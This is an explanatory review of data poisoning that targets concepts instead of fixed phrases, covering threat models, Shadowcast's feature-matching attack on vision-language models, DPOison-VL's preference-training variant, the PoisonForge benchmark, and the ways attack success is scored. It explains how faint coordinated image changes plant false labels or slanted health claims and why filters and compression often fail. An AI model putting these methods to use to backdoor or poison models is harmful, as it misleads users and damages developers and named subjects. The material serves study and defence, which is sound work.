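# Data poisoning aimed at a concept rather than a fixed phrase

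## What a poisoning attack can aim at

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first cases to 2006, against software that recognised computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. A spam filter is a classifier, which picks one answer from a short list, so an attacker could aim for little more than a wrong answer. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks ranging from flipped labels, which make a model worse overall, to backdoors. A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular feature of the input, the trigger, activates it. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a single word, a sentence or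 a style of writing.

Models that write text, describe photographs or draw pictures produce open-ended output, so an attacker can aim at a single wrong word, a point of view, or a false account of some subject that the model words differently each time. The broader goals have a concept-level target. The meaning of the input or output defines the goal, so many different wordings or images can satisfy it.

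### How training examples shape a model

A language or image model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The training program gives the model an example, compares the model's output with the output in the example, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the example's output more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A model tends to describe crisps as unhealthy because people did so in many of its training examples, not because anyone wrote down a rule. An attacker who contributes examples shifts the parameters in the same way as every honest author.

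Developers usually train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of raw internet text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of carefully written answers, and often on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Attackers can add poisoned data at any stage.

A poisoning attack need not use much data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included planted documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a fixed string. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must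 control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. The experiment undercuts that assumption for a crude target, but it doesn't show how many documents it would take to teach a model a slanted opinion.

### Who can insert the examples

The public web gives attackers the broadest access to training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, from which each user downloads the images afresh. Web domains lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve different images from the old addresses. They calculated that they could have taken over 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets, for 60 dollars. That is 40,000 images in a set of 400 million.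 They also found a weakness in Wikipedia, whose official snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order. Someone could edit an article minutes before it is copied, and the moderators' later correction would not reach the snapshot that developers use for training.

Both routes have limits. Someone who buys a domain controls the image but not its caption, which is already in the published list. Carlini and colleagues showed that attacks were possible, but when they wrote, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Six of the ten datasets have since added a check that the downloaded file matches the original.

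Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and better guarded than web data, but developers often gather them from contractors, volunteers or shared public collections, any of which might include a dishonest contributor. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data less than that of poisoning web data.

Many companies build on a model that somebody else trained. A dishonest supplier of such a model has the most power of any attacker, because it can tamper with the training procedure or the parameters as well as the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning, and uses data poisoning only for cases in which the attacker changes nothing but the data and the victim trains the model using their own procedure. The distinction matters when comparing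 results, because an attack that needs control of the training procedure is weak evidence of what a planted web page could do.

### Misleading prompts and planted pages

NIST classifies attacks on generative models by what the attacker controls. An attacker who writes a manipulative prompt needs only an ordinary user's access and does not change the model's parameters. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *Shadowcast* that such prompts do not affect most people, who use models innocently and never write one. A poisoned model, however, can mislead someone who asks an everyday question.

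Retrieval poisoning can also reach innocent users. The attacker plants web pages that a chatbot reads while answering, which NIST classes as control of resources. This does not affect training, and the false answer lasts only as long as the chatbot keeps finding the page. Data poisoning changes the model's parameters, so deleting the page after training does not undo it. The same page can serve both attacks if a crawler collects it for a training set and a chatbot later retrieves it, so a false answer alone is not enough to identify which attack produced it.

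### The parts of a threat model

Claims about poisoning mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of learning at which the attack occurs. Naming the victim is also useful when the attack is meant to produce misleading output.

A poisoning attack may aim to make a system unusable, extract private information, get around restrictions on the system's use, or make the system produce output that serves the attacker. NIST calls the last of these an integrity violation. Most attacks on concepts are of this kind, and they leave the model working and its users still trusting it.

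An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know the whole system including its parameters, to "black-box", where they know almost nothing about its internals. Their capability covers how many examples they can plant, and of what kind. In a "clean-label" attack, each planted example must look correct to a human reader, with a caption that fits its picture or an answer that fits its question. This restriction means the attacker must poison more examples. In one study that Fendley and colleagues review, an attack with wrong labels reached 90% success after poisoning 0.145% of a dataset, while the clean-label version needed 1.5%, about ten times as much.

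A poisoning attack can target pre-training, fine-tuning or a later update. It usually harms both the developer, who trains on the bad data, and a reader who believes the model's answer without ever having heard of the dataset. An attack on a subject such as a politician or a product also harms that subject.

Souly and colleagues, who ran the gibberish experiment, assumed an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples at will, in pre-training or fine-tuning, and who wants the model to misbehave when the trigger is present and seem normal otherwise. If one of these assumptions changed, for example if each planted document had to read as honest prose, the number of documents needed might no longer be 250.

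### Where a concept can enter

An attacker chooses which inputs to affect and what output to produce. The attacker can define each by a concept or by a fixed phrase, independently of the other, which gives four combinations.

In a classic backdoor, a rare string in the input triggers a fixed label or phrase, so neither the trigger nor the output is a concept. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) broadens the output with "model spinning", which makes a summariser favourable, in whatever words suit the article, when the text mentions a chosen name. Shadowcast, which poisons models that answer questions about pictures, broadens the input. The Shadowcast paper uses "original concept" for what the picture really shows and "destination concept" for what the attacker wants the model to say about it. The destination is a specific wrong name or class in the label attack and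 a coherent misleading account in the persuasion attack.

| | Fixed label or words wanted | A certain meaning wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Set off by a string | String in, label out: the classic backdoor. A meaningless string makes a classifier call any review positive. | Name in, slant out: model spinning. A summary turns favourable when the article names a chosen company. |
| Set off by a concept | Concept in, fixed words out: Shadowcast's label attack. The model takes photographs of Donald Trump for Joe Biden. | Concept in, narrative out: Shadowcast's persuasion attack. The model describes photographs of junk food as healthy and nutritious. |

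Two newer papers cover mixed cases, in which only the trigger or only the output is a concept. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the trigger is an object such as a surfboard. A separate classifier scores how strongly each training picture shows the object, and the attacker poisons the pictures that score above a cut-off. The finished model then inserts one fixed phrase into its captions for pictures of that object. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes the reverse case in models that produce both text and images. A trigger in the written prompt brings out a chosen concept, which may appear as a logo in a picture or as praise in a sentence.

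The output columns are less distinct than they look in the table. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned language models, compares a fixed word such as "Guatemala" with a category such as any country in Central America. The category is a concept, but a short list of acceptable words can cover it, whereas no list could cover every way to make junk food sound healthy.

A person's name is a borderline case on the input side because it is both a string that a program can match and a topic, the person it refers to. The literature treats names both ways. Fendley and colleagues give "all data points containing a specific name" as an example of selection by string, then discuss attacks on James Bond and Joe Biden as attacks on concepts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define their trigger as a word in the text but call the backdoor "semantic" because it works on articles that the attacker neither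 wrote nor edited. The two readings could be tested with an article that identifies a politician only by office and an article about someone else with the same name. If the slant appears in the first, the model has attached it to the person; if it appears in the second, the slant depends at least partly on the letters. This ambiguity largely disappears with photographs, since a face contains no string to match.

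### Concrete and meta-function definitions

Fendley and colleagues turned this loose talk of concepts into a scheme for describing attacks. They searched for papers published since 2018 on poisoning language models, kept 65, and recorded 34 traits of each. Their scheme divides an attack into the poison set (the data points the attacker selects), the trigger function (the change the attacker makes to them) and the poison behaviour (the output the attacker wants). Each part can be defined concretely, as a fixed operation on the text, or by a "meta-function", which tests whether a concept is present.

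The poison set can be concrete, such as every text that contains a certain keyword, or defined by a meta-function, such as every text that discusses political issues. A concrete trigger function can insert the letters "cf" into a sentence, while one defined by a meta-function can rewrite the sentence in an unusual grammatical form. The task can be a concrete one, where the attacker chooses a label or word for the output, or a meta-task, where the attacker's goal is written as a test on the output's meaning, such as "does this contain an insult?"

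The trigger function can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. An attack with this "identity trigger" plants behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs belonging to the poison set. NIST, writing about predictive models, describes backdoors as attacks that require control of both the training data and the test data, because someone has to present the trigger to the finished model. With an identity trigger, ordinary users do this unknowingly when they ask about politics or upload a photograph of a meal. An attacker can also alter the training examples and still rely on unaltered inputs later, as Shadowcast does.

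Of the 65 papers, 27 contribute to what the review calls concept poisons, a category in which the concept can be either the trigger or the intended output. Some of these papers study attacks that use grammar or style as the trigger and produce an ordinary wrong label. The category also includes a 2020 experiment by Chan and colleagues in which mentioning a waitress in a restaurant review changes the label a classifier gives it. Fewer than 27 papers are therefore about slanted or persuasive output.

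### Counting a success

An attack needs a score. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the output meets the attacker's success test. Fendley and colleagues define it as the average of a success function over the test set:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(y_i, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of test inputs, *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of them (with the trigger, if there is one), *M(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the poisoned model's output, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct answer. The success function *F* returns a number from 0 to 1, and choosing this function is the hard part.

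For a classic backdoor, *F* is easy to choose. It is 1 if the output equals the attacker's target and 0 otherwise, so a few lines of code can score every output unambiguously. Souly and colleagues used a similar measure in another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They reported the percentage of outputs that switched. They also checked for spillover, which is planted behaviour on inputs outside the intended target, by trying strings that resembled the trigger and counting how often the model kept to English.

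Exact matching cannot measure success when an attack targets a meaning, because a poisoned summariser could praise a company in a hundred different ways without matching a given target sentence. The success function then has to be the meta-task itself, *F = φ(M(x<sub>i</sub>))*, where *φ* scores the output for the wanted property, for instance from 0 for a hostile summary to 1 for a glowing one. Usually another model does the scoring.

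The score then depends on decisions that exact matching does not require. Suppose four summaries receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The researcher could report the average, which is 0.6, or the success rate, which is 75% if scores above 0.5 count as successes and 50% if the cut-off is 0.7. In one place, Fendley and colleagues treat values between 0 and 1 as uncertainty about whether the attack succeeded, and in another as the strength of the effect. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that a summary is probably favourable or that it is certainly, but only mildly, favourable.

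The function also no longer includes the correct answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, so a favourable summary of an already favourable article counts as a success, even though an unpoisoned model would have written a similar summary. To find out how many successes the poison caused, a researcher needs to run the same test on a control copy of the model, trained the same way but without the poison.

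## Shadowcast, one method aimed at a label and at a narrative

The terms "label attack" and "persuasion attack" come from the Shadowcast paper, which Xu and colleagues presented in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The paper concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text. The researchers used the same method, model and clean training data for both attacks, so differences in the results should come mostly from the attacks' goals or from how the researchers scored each attack.

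### The attacker's position

Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a limited number of image-text pairs to a dataset for visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions about pictures. The attacker controls nothing during or after training. The attack requires pictures of the original and destination concepts, which anyone can collect from the web.

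Shadowcast is a clean-label attack, meaning that its captions match their images. Earlier attacks on models that combine images and text used mismatched pairs. The researchers argue that matching captions suit fine-tuning, because developers choose fine-tuning data more carefully than raw web data, and a reviewer would notice a caption that contradicts its image.

Shadowcast covers two levels of attacker knowledge. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has the model's vision encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers, but needs no access to the rest. This is plausible when a developer builds on a public encoder, as many do. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot examine the victim's model and prepares the poison with a different public model, in the hope that the effect carries over.

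### How a picture can show one concept and encode another

A vision encoder turns an image into numbers called features, and the language part of the model works from these features, not from the pixels. Two photographs of hamburgers in different light have very different pixels, but a good encoder gives them similar features. However, the encoder's measure of similarity comes from its training and does not always match what people see.

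A simplified encoder shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that one feature is a weighted sum of all the colour values in a picture:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

*x<sub>i</sub>* is a colour value between 0 and 255, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. Suppose the picture has 200,000 colour values and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises a value by 2 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 2 where its weight is negative. A person would struggle to see any of these changes, but they all move the feature in the same direction, by a total of 200,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 4,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the feature by about 9. A real encoder is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but many small, coordinated changes to its input can add up in a similar way.

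To make a model describe junk food as healthy, Shadowcast starts with a photograph of a nutritious meal and a text that truthfully describes it as healthy. The attacker alters the photograph slightly until the model's encoder produces features similar to those of a hamburger. A person still sees a nutritious meal with a fitting description, but during training the model receives hamburger-like features with a text about vitamins and fibre, and its parameters shift to associate the two. When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of a hamburger, the encoder produces similar features and the model writes about vitamins and fibre.

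The label attack works the same way. The attacker uses pictures of Joe Biden, texts that name him, and features that resemble those of Donald Trump.

Developers usually leave the vision encoder unchanged during visual instruction tuning and adjust the other parts of the model. The finished model then still has the encoder that the attacker used to prepare the poison.

The method also hides the subject of the attack. To a person, the poisoned examples in the Trump task look like pictures of Biden with correct captions, so a reviewer who checked every picture of Trump in the dataset for tampering would miss them.

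### The four tasks

Xu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaVA-1.5, a public vision-language model. Their clean training data was a set of 3,500 pictures with detailed descriptions, which the developers of another model, MiniGPT-4, had used for visual instruction tuning.

Two of the tasks were label attacks. One aimed to make the model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, and the other a car's check-engine light for the low-fuel light. The two persuasion attacks aimed to make it describe junk food as healthy and nutritious, and playing video games as good for children's physical health.

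The researchers collected pictures from Google's image search and sorted them by hand. They used about 200 pictures of each concept to make the poison and kept another 200 pictures of each original concept for testing. They then added between 5 and 200 poison samples to the 3,500 clean pairs and trained a separate model for each amount.

In the junk-food experiment, the researchers searched for "hamburger" and "hamburger and fries", so the original concept was only one kind of junk food. The experiment shows that the planted behaviour extends to hamburgers the model had never seen, but not whether the model would also recommend doughnuts or crisps.

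Fifty poison samples make up about 1.4% of 3,500 pairs but would be a far smaller share of a large commercial dataset. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of documents could be enough at any model size, but their target was gibberish output from a text model. The Shadowcast experiments varied the amount of poison and kept the clean data the same, so they cannot show whether 50 samples would still be enough among a million.

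### Results for the two label attacks

With 30 poison samples, under 1% of the training data, the label attacks succeeded on more than 60% of the test pictures. With 50 samples, the success rate was over 95% for Trump and over 80% for the engine light.

Xu and colleagues scored these answers by string matching, counting an answer as a success if it contained the destination name and did not contain the original one. This works well for names because there are few ways to write "Joe Biden". However, an answer that identified Trump as "Joe Biden, who defeated Donald Trump in 2020" would count as a failure even though the attack had worked.

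The engine-light task shows that an attack aimed only at a label can also produce bad advice, because a model that writes in sentences also describes what the label implies. In the published examples, the poisoned model wrote that the fuel was low and the car needed refuelling soon. A driver who believed this would fill the tank and ignore a fault in the engine.

The researchers checked for general damage with VizWiz and GQA, two standard tests of answering questions about pictures. VizWiz uses questions blind people asked about their own photographs, and GQA uses questions about the objects in a scene. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one. These tests would reveal a model that had become worse overall, but they are poorly suited to finding spillover onto closely related subjects. The scores might hardly have changed if the model had started to identify other politicians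 as Biden.

### Scoring a narrative

String matching can miss successful persuasion attacks. Xu and colleagues give the example "The food is good for health", which has the meaning the attacker wants but does not contain the words "healthy food". They therefore used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether each question and answer described the food as healthy, or the activity as good for physical health.

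The Shadowcast paper describes the method as highly effective for both kinds of goal with as few as 50 poison samples. For LLaVA-1.5, it shows the persuasion success rates in a graph but doesn't give the percentages in the text. For a second model, MiniGPT-v2, it reports success rates above 50% on all four tasks with about the same amount of poison.

The video-game results are harder to interpret than the others because LLaVA-1.5, even when trained only on clean data, described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test pictures. The researchers conclude that Shadowcast can shift a model's answers even on a subject where the model started out neutral. With this baseline, a 50% success rate on the task could also occur without any effect from the poison.

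In the main experiments, the researchers asked the model "Is the food in the image healthy?" and "Is this activity good for physical health?" A bare "Yes" would satisfy the judge, so the success rate measures which answer the model gave, not how well it argued for it. Scored this way, a persuasion attack differs little from a label attack with "healthy" and "unhealthy" as the labels. The attack also worked when the researchers tried three other wordings of each question, none of which they had used in training.

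In the sample answers, one poisoned model described a hamburger and fries as a meal of fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. For another hamburger and fries, it listed broccoli and a protein-rich meat. A hamburger may well contain lettuce and tomato, but broccoli is less likely. These answers seem to describe a different meal, as one would expect from a method that attaches descriptions of healthy meals to the features of a hamburger.

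Similarly, in one of the video-game examples, the clean model recognised a girl playing video games, while the poisoned model described her playing with a toy such as a toy car and praised the benefits for her motor skills. But in another, the poisoned model correctly identified the video games and argued that they improve reflexes and coordination and can be a fun way to exercise.

The last answer is closer to what "persuasion" usually means, because the model describes the picture correctly but draws a misleading conclusion from it. Anyone looking at the plate can see that there is no broccoli, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether a game improves a child's reflexes. The judge counts both kinds of answer as successes, so the success rate does not show how often each occurred.

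### The human ratings

Xu and colleagues also asked 11 people to rate answers to the persuasion questions. The answers came from the clean LLaVA-1.5 and from versions poisoned with 50 and 100 samples. The participants completed 18 surveys of 30 answers each, or 270 answers for each of the two tasks.

Participants first judged whether each answer agreed with the attacker's target, and their decisions matched those of GPT-3.5-turbo 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the model judge counted these answers correctly. The test was easy, though, because the verdicts in the published answers are explicit, and most of the answers begin with "Yes" or "No". The result does not show that a model judge could recognise a slant in an article with no explicit verdict. Each participant rated a different set of answers, so the study could not measure how often people disagree with one another.

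The participants then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence (logical flow and consistency) and for relevance to the picture. The poisoned models' answers remained coherent, and their relevance was mostly unchanged. It fell slightly on the junk-food task, which is consistent with answers that mentioned vegetables that may not have been on the plate.

The survey instructions told participants not to base these ratings on whether the answer was correct about the target concept. Participants judged coherence without looking at the picture. In a worked example, the recommended coherence score was the maximum for a false answer that explained how a sandwich's vegetables made it healthy. The recommended score was only 3 for the true statement that hamburgers are not healthy food, because that answer gave no explanation. A high coherence score therefore partly reflects how much the model wrote.

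The researchers treat coherence as a sign that the answers could persuade someone, which is partly reasonable because a garbled answer is unlikely to convince anybody. But they did not ask participants whether they believed the answers, or measure anyone's opinion of hamburgers before and after reading an answer.

### When the attacker has the wrong encoder

In the black-box experiments, Xu and colleagues prepared the poison with either InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and used it to train LLaVA-1.5. The three models have different vision encoders. The attack was weaker overall than when the attacker had the target model's encoder, but it usually still worked, and adding more poison usually made it stronger. The researchers suggest that the attack transfers between models because an altered picture that misleads one vision model often misleads others.

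The exception was the junk-food task with poison from MiniGPT-v2, where adding poison did not consistently increase success. The transfer did work at least once, since the paper's opening illustration shows a LLaVA-1.5 model praising a hamburger and fries after training on poison from MiniGPT-v2. But an attacker in this case could not rely on adding samples to make up for the wrong encoder.

Ordinary image processing gave only partial protection. The attack remained effective on all four tasks when the researchers randomly resized and cropped the training pictures, and on three when they applied JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. An attacker who expects compression can prepare for it, and doing so raised the success rate on every task.

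### From descriptions to preferences

Shadowcast poisons training data in which each picture has one description. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) moved the attack to preference training, in which each picture and question come with two answers, one marked as better. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model's parameters to make the marked answer more likely relative to the other.

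Their attacker contributes pairs of answers in which the better one is correctly marked. For a picture of Biden, the better answer names Biden and the worse one names Trump. The attacker alters only the picture, too faintly for a person to notice. The attacker has full access to the starting model, which is more than Shadowcast requires, and uses it to choose alterations for their effect on training. They are meant to make training on a correct answer about Biden push the model's parameters toward calling Trump "Biden".

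Jian and Yang reused Shadowcast's pictures of Trump and Biden and added two colour tasks, in which the attack tries to make the model call a red car blue and a red traffic light green. They compared several kinds of training data on Qwen3-VL-2B, a recent public model with about two billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rates when the poison amounted to 2% of the clean data for Trump and the traffic light, and 5% for the car.

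| Added training data | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs, pictures unaltered | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Correct pairs, random alterations | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct pairs, features matched as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct pairs, alterations from DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Preferences openly reversed, pictures unaltered | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

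The random alterations had almost no effect, so the attack depends on coordinated changes rather than on noise in general. DPOison-VL's correctly marked pairs worked about as well as pairs with openly reversed preferences, so checking that every preference is correctly marked would give little protection.

Shadowcast's way of matching features did badly in Jian and Yang's experiment, and they suggest this is because preference training depends on finer differences in meaning than a class label does. However, their experiment changed both the model and the kind of training, so it does not establish which change made the method fail. They also needed about 246 poisoned pairs, equal to 2% of their 12,283 clean pairs. That is roughly five times the 50 samples that were enough for Xu and colleagues' label attacks with Shadowcast.

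The new study also reports success rates for the junk-food attack. With 2% poison, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87% on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B, which belongs to a different model family. With 5%, the rates were 97.5%, 98% and 73.5%. On Qwen3-VL-2B with 2% poison, the persuasion target was no harder to achieve than the false identification of Trump. However, Jian and Yang give no clean-control rate for junk food, so part of the 97% could in principle reflect what the model would have said without poisoning.

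Shadowcast also reports "clean accuracy", the share of correct answers about the destination concept. After poisoning, Qwen3-VL-2B still identified Biden in 86% of his pictures, against 88.5% for the clean control. The model still recognises Biden, but a model that called everybody Biden would get a perfect score on this measure. Likewise, a model that praised every meal would do very well on pictures of healthy food. Testing whether the poisoning affects other subjects requires pictures of a third subject, such as another politician or a green car. Scores on VizWiz and GQA changed little, which makes very broad damage unlikely but does not rule out errors on similar subjects.

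Jian and Yang checked the scoring by comparing a model judge with string matching and with their own reading of the answers. For Trump, the three methods gave success rates of 79.8%, 79.5% and 79.5%. The largest gap on any task was 2.5 percentage points. Unlike string matching, the judge was instructed to ignore names that appeared only as background. The close agreement supports the scores for names and colours, where string matching already works, but Jian and Yang did not report the same comparison for the junk-food answers.

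### Transfer and filtering in the newer models

Jian and Yang tested transfer between models with a stricter control than Shadowcast used. They prepared the altered pictures on Qwen3-VL-2B, then trained each of three other models twice on the same preference pairs, once with the alterations and once without. Any difference between the two runs must come from the alterations, not from the texts or the choice of pictures.

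The traffic-light attack succeeded on 41% to 59% of test pictures in the other models, compared with 98% in the original. The Trump attack's success rate fell from 79.8% to between 12.5% and 20.5%. Without the alterations, every rate was 0.5% or lower. The effect therefore carries over to other models, but an attacker who has to guess which model the victim will train loses much of it.

The InternVL models were a further complication because they tend to refuse to identify people. Before preference training, InternVL3.5-8B did not correctly name Biden in any of the test pictures. These refusals make the models poor subjects for an attack on names, but the models have no such tendency with questions about food.

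Filters that look for unusual training pictures also performed poorly. Jian and Yang tested three on the car and traffic-light tasks, using separate public encoders to compare the pictures. When the best filter flagged 10% of the training pictures, it caught about 13% of the poisoned ones, compared with 10% for random selection. Compression worked better against the car attack, keeping its success low even with larger amounts of poison, but the Trump attack remained strong.

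### Attacks that put the trigger back

Several other recent studies on vision-language models return to triggers that must be added to the input. In *CBV* (2026), the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the models that others will train on it. The poisoned pictures look similar to clean ones, as in Shadowcast, but the trained model gives the attacker's answer only when a picture contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. This suits an attacker who can supply the picture later, but it would not mislead people who photograph their own lunch.

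*Phantasia* (2026) narrows that gap by using as its trigger the kind of image noise that poor light or a warm camera sensor can produce. An ordinary user's photograph might then set off the planted behaviour without the attacker's help. The trigger still depends on the picture's condition, not its subject, so the attacker could not use it to single out photographs of junk food.

Fixed text is still a common target. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that insert a preset web address or sentence into a caption while still describing the picture. Models trained with only the usual objective could produce captions that no longer match the picture and contain nonsense such as "eating a spoon". Changing the objective to fix this requires control of the training, which Shadowcast's attacker does not have.

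A second attack in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* targets models with an intermediate layer that represents named concepts in the input. It interferes with those concepts inside the model to cause confusion, and it can affect labels that did not appear in the backdoor training. However, it requires this particular kind of model, whereas Shadowcast needs only a vision encoder.

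The literature has not settled on how to classify Shadowcast. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates it from attacks with triggers but files it under "label poisoning", with Trump and Biden as the example, which fits only half of the original paper. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for attacks with triggers, uses five categories of goal: targeted refusal, malicious injection, jailbreak (getting around a model's restrictions), concept substitution and perceptual hijack. It reports each success rate with and without the trigger, so every poisoned model serves as its own control. Shadowcast has no trigger to remove, so only a separately trained clean model can show how the model would have answered without the poison.

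## PoisonForge, the same attack with a fixed word and with a category

Shadowcast's label and persuasion attacks differed in both the attacker's goal and the scoring method. *PoisonForge* makes a narrower comparison. The attacker wants a language model's answers to include either a set word, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. Both versions are scored by a word search, so the comparison can test whether a broader target is harder to plant.

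### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

The attacker adds a few instructions and answers to a public fine-tuning dataset, which a developer downloads without checking. The attacker controls nothing else about the training. All the poisoned examples belong to one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the attacker wants the finished model to use a chosen word whenever it performs that task. The task itself is the trigger, so the attack needs no trigger phrase. Each task comes with its own instruction, and the researchers did not test other wordings, so a model could be responding to the words of the instruction rather than to the idea of writing a poem.

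The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 harmless examples (50 from each of 20 tasks) and usually 10 poisoned ones. The three target tasks were writing a poem from a title, expanding a summary of an event into a story, and writing a story around given facts. They chose creative tasks because a stray country or year stands out less in a story than in the answer to a maths problem.

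None of the harmless examples came from the target task, so when the target was poetry, every poetry example in the fine-tuning data contained the attacker's word. A real dataset might also include poems without that word, and the benchmark does not measure how much these would weaken the attack.

Harmless examples of other tasks might even help the attacker. In experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples strengthened the link between a trigger and a planted trait, although one experiment still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. A simple statistical model suggests that this happens because clean examples provide a contrast that makes it easier to learn that the trait goes with the trigger. The 1,000 harmless examples in *PoisonForge* could provide the same kind of contrast between poems and everything else, but the paper did not test this by varying their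 number.

### Success and spillover as word searches

An answer passes the benchmark's success test if it contains at least one word from a list of words that satisfy the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of answers that pass on 500 requests for the target task. The spillover rate is the share that pass on 500 requests from 50 other tasks that were absent from the training data.

The list has one entry in fixed mode and between 7 and 86 in category mode, so an answer has more ways to count as a success in category mode. The search matches whole words, so "Guatemalan" does not count as "Guatemala", which could make the reported rates too low. It also ignores context, so a poem about longing for Guatemala and a poem about never having heard of it both count as successes.

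### Overall success and spillover

On the poem task, with answers of about 500 words, the average success rate across all 12 models and 16 versions of the attack was 38.8%. The versions combined four types of target, the two modes, and either one or five mentions of the word in each poisoned answer. On the other two tasks, the average was 22.0% for expanding a summary and 12.3% for writing around given facts.

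The most effective version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Mistral-7B, at 57.1%, and the highest rate was 91.5%, on Qwen-3-8B. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability. With a fixed word, average success was 26.0% for one mention and 57.7% for five.

These figures come from LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and trains only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers instead adjusted all the parameters of three models, known as full fine-tuning, average success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison's influence. But their learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was ten times lower for full fine-tuning, so the difference may not come from the method alone.

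Spillover averaged 0.47%, and the highest rate for any model in any version was 6.6%. An average over 50 tasks can hide a concentrated problem, though, because one fully affected task would add only two percentage points. Some of the same researchers found such cases in a follow-up, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026). They trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 141 tasks. In 23 versions, the planted content also appeared in at least 60% of the answers to some task other than the target. The proportion may be lower for other models or with less poison, because Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average spillover in the original benchmark and many of the new versions had three or five times as much poison.

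### Years, countries, birds and singers

The effect of widening the target varied by category. The table shows the category results for poems when each poisoned answer mentioned its word five times. The last column gives the average over the 12 models.

| Fixed word | Category (length of list) | Different members in the poison | Success in category mode | Different members in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
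| 1997 | Years from 1970 to 2025 (56) | 7 | 77.9% | 39 |
| Guatemala | Central American countries (7) | 2 | 59.4% | 5 |
| birds | Bird species (22) | 3 | 51.4% | 12 |
| Michael Jackson | Male pop singers (80 or 86, in different parts of the paper) | 3 | 12.7% | 7 |

Results for fixed words varied much less, from 50.4% for "Michael Jackson" to 64.5% for "1997". The attack did better with the category of years than with "1997", but far worse with the category of male pop singers than with "Michael Jackson". Category mode also did slightly better for countries on this task, but the researchers found no clear difference for countries across all three tasks.

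The two modes also differ slightly in ways other than the breadth of the target. The poisoned answers printed fixed words in capitals. For animals, the fixed word was "birds", which is not in the category's list of species such as eagle and swan. "Birds" is also a very common word, so fixed mode's advantage for animals may partly come from how readily models write it even without poisoning.

Of the distinct years in the output, 82% had not appeared in the poisoned examples. The researchers take this as evidence that the models learned a rule such as "insert a year". But for names, the models mostly repeated two or three singers from the poisoned examples, such as Bruno Mars and Shawn Mendes.

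Comparing these novelty rates across categories requires care. Each distinct word counts once, so a singer who appeared in one poem counts as much as one who appeared in fifty. The rate also depends on the size of the category. Two of the seven Central American countries were in the poison, so a model that used all seven would have a novelty rate of 71%, while a model that used all 56 years would have a rate of 88%. The observed rate for countries was 52%.

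### Why structure might matter

The researchers say the gap exists because years and countries form well-defined, finite sets that a model can extend from a few examples, whereas personal names are numerous and varied. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The length of the list cannot be the whole explanation, because years were the easier target even though their list is eight times as long as the list of countries.

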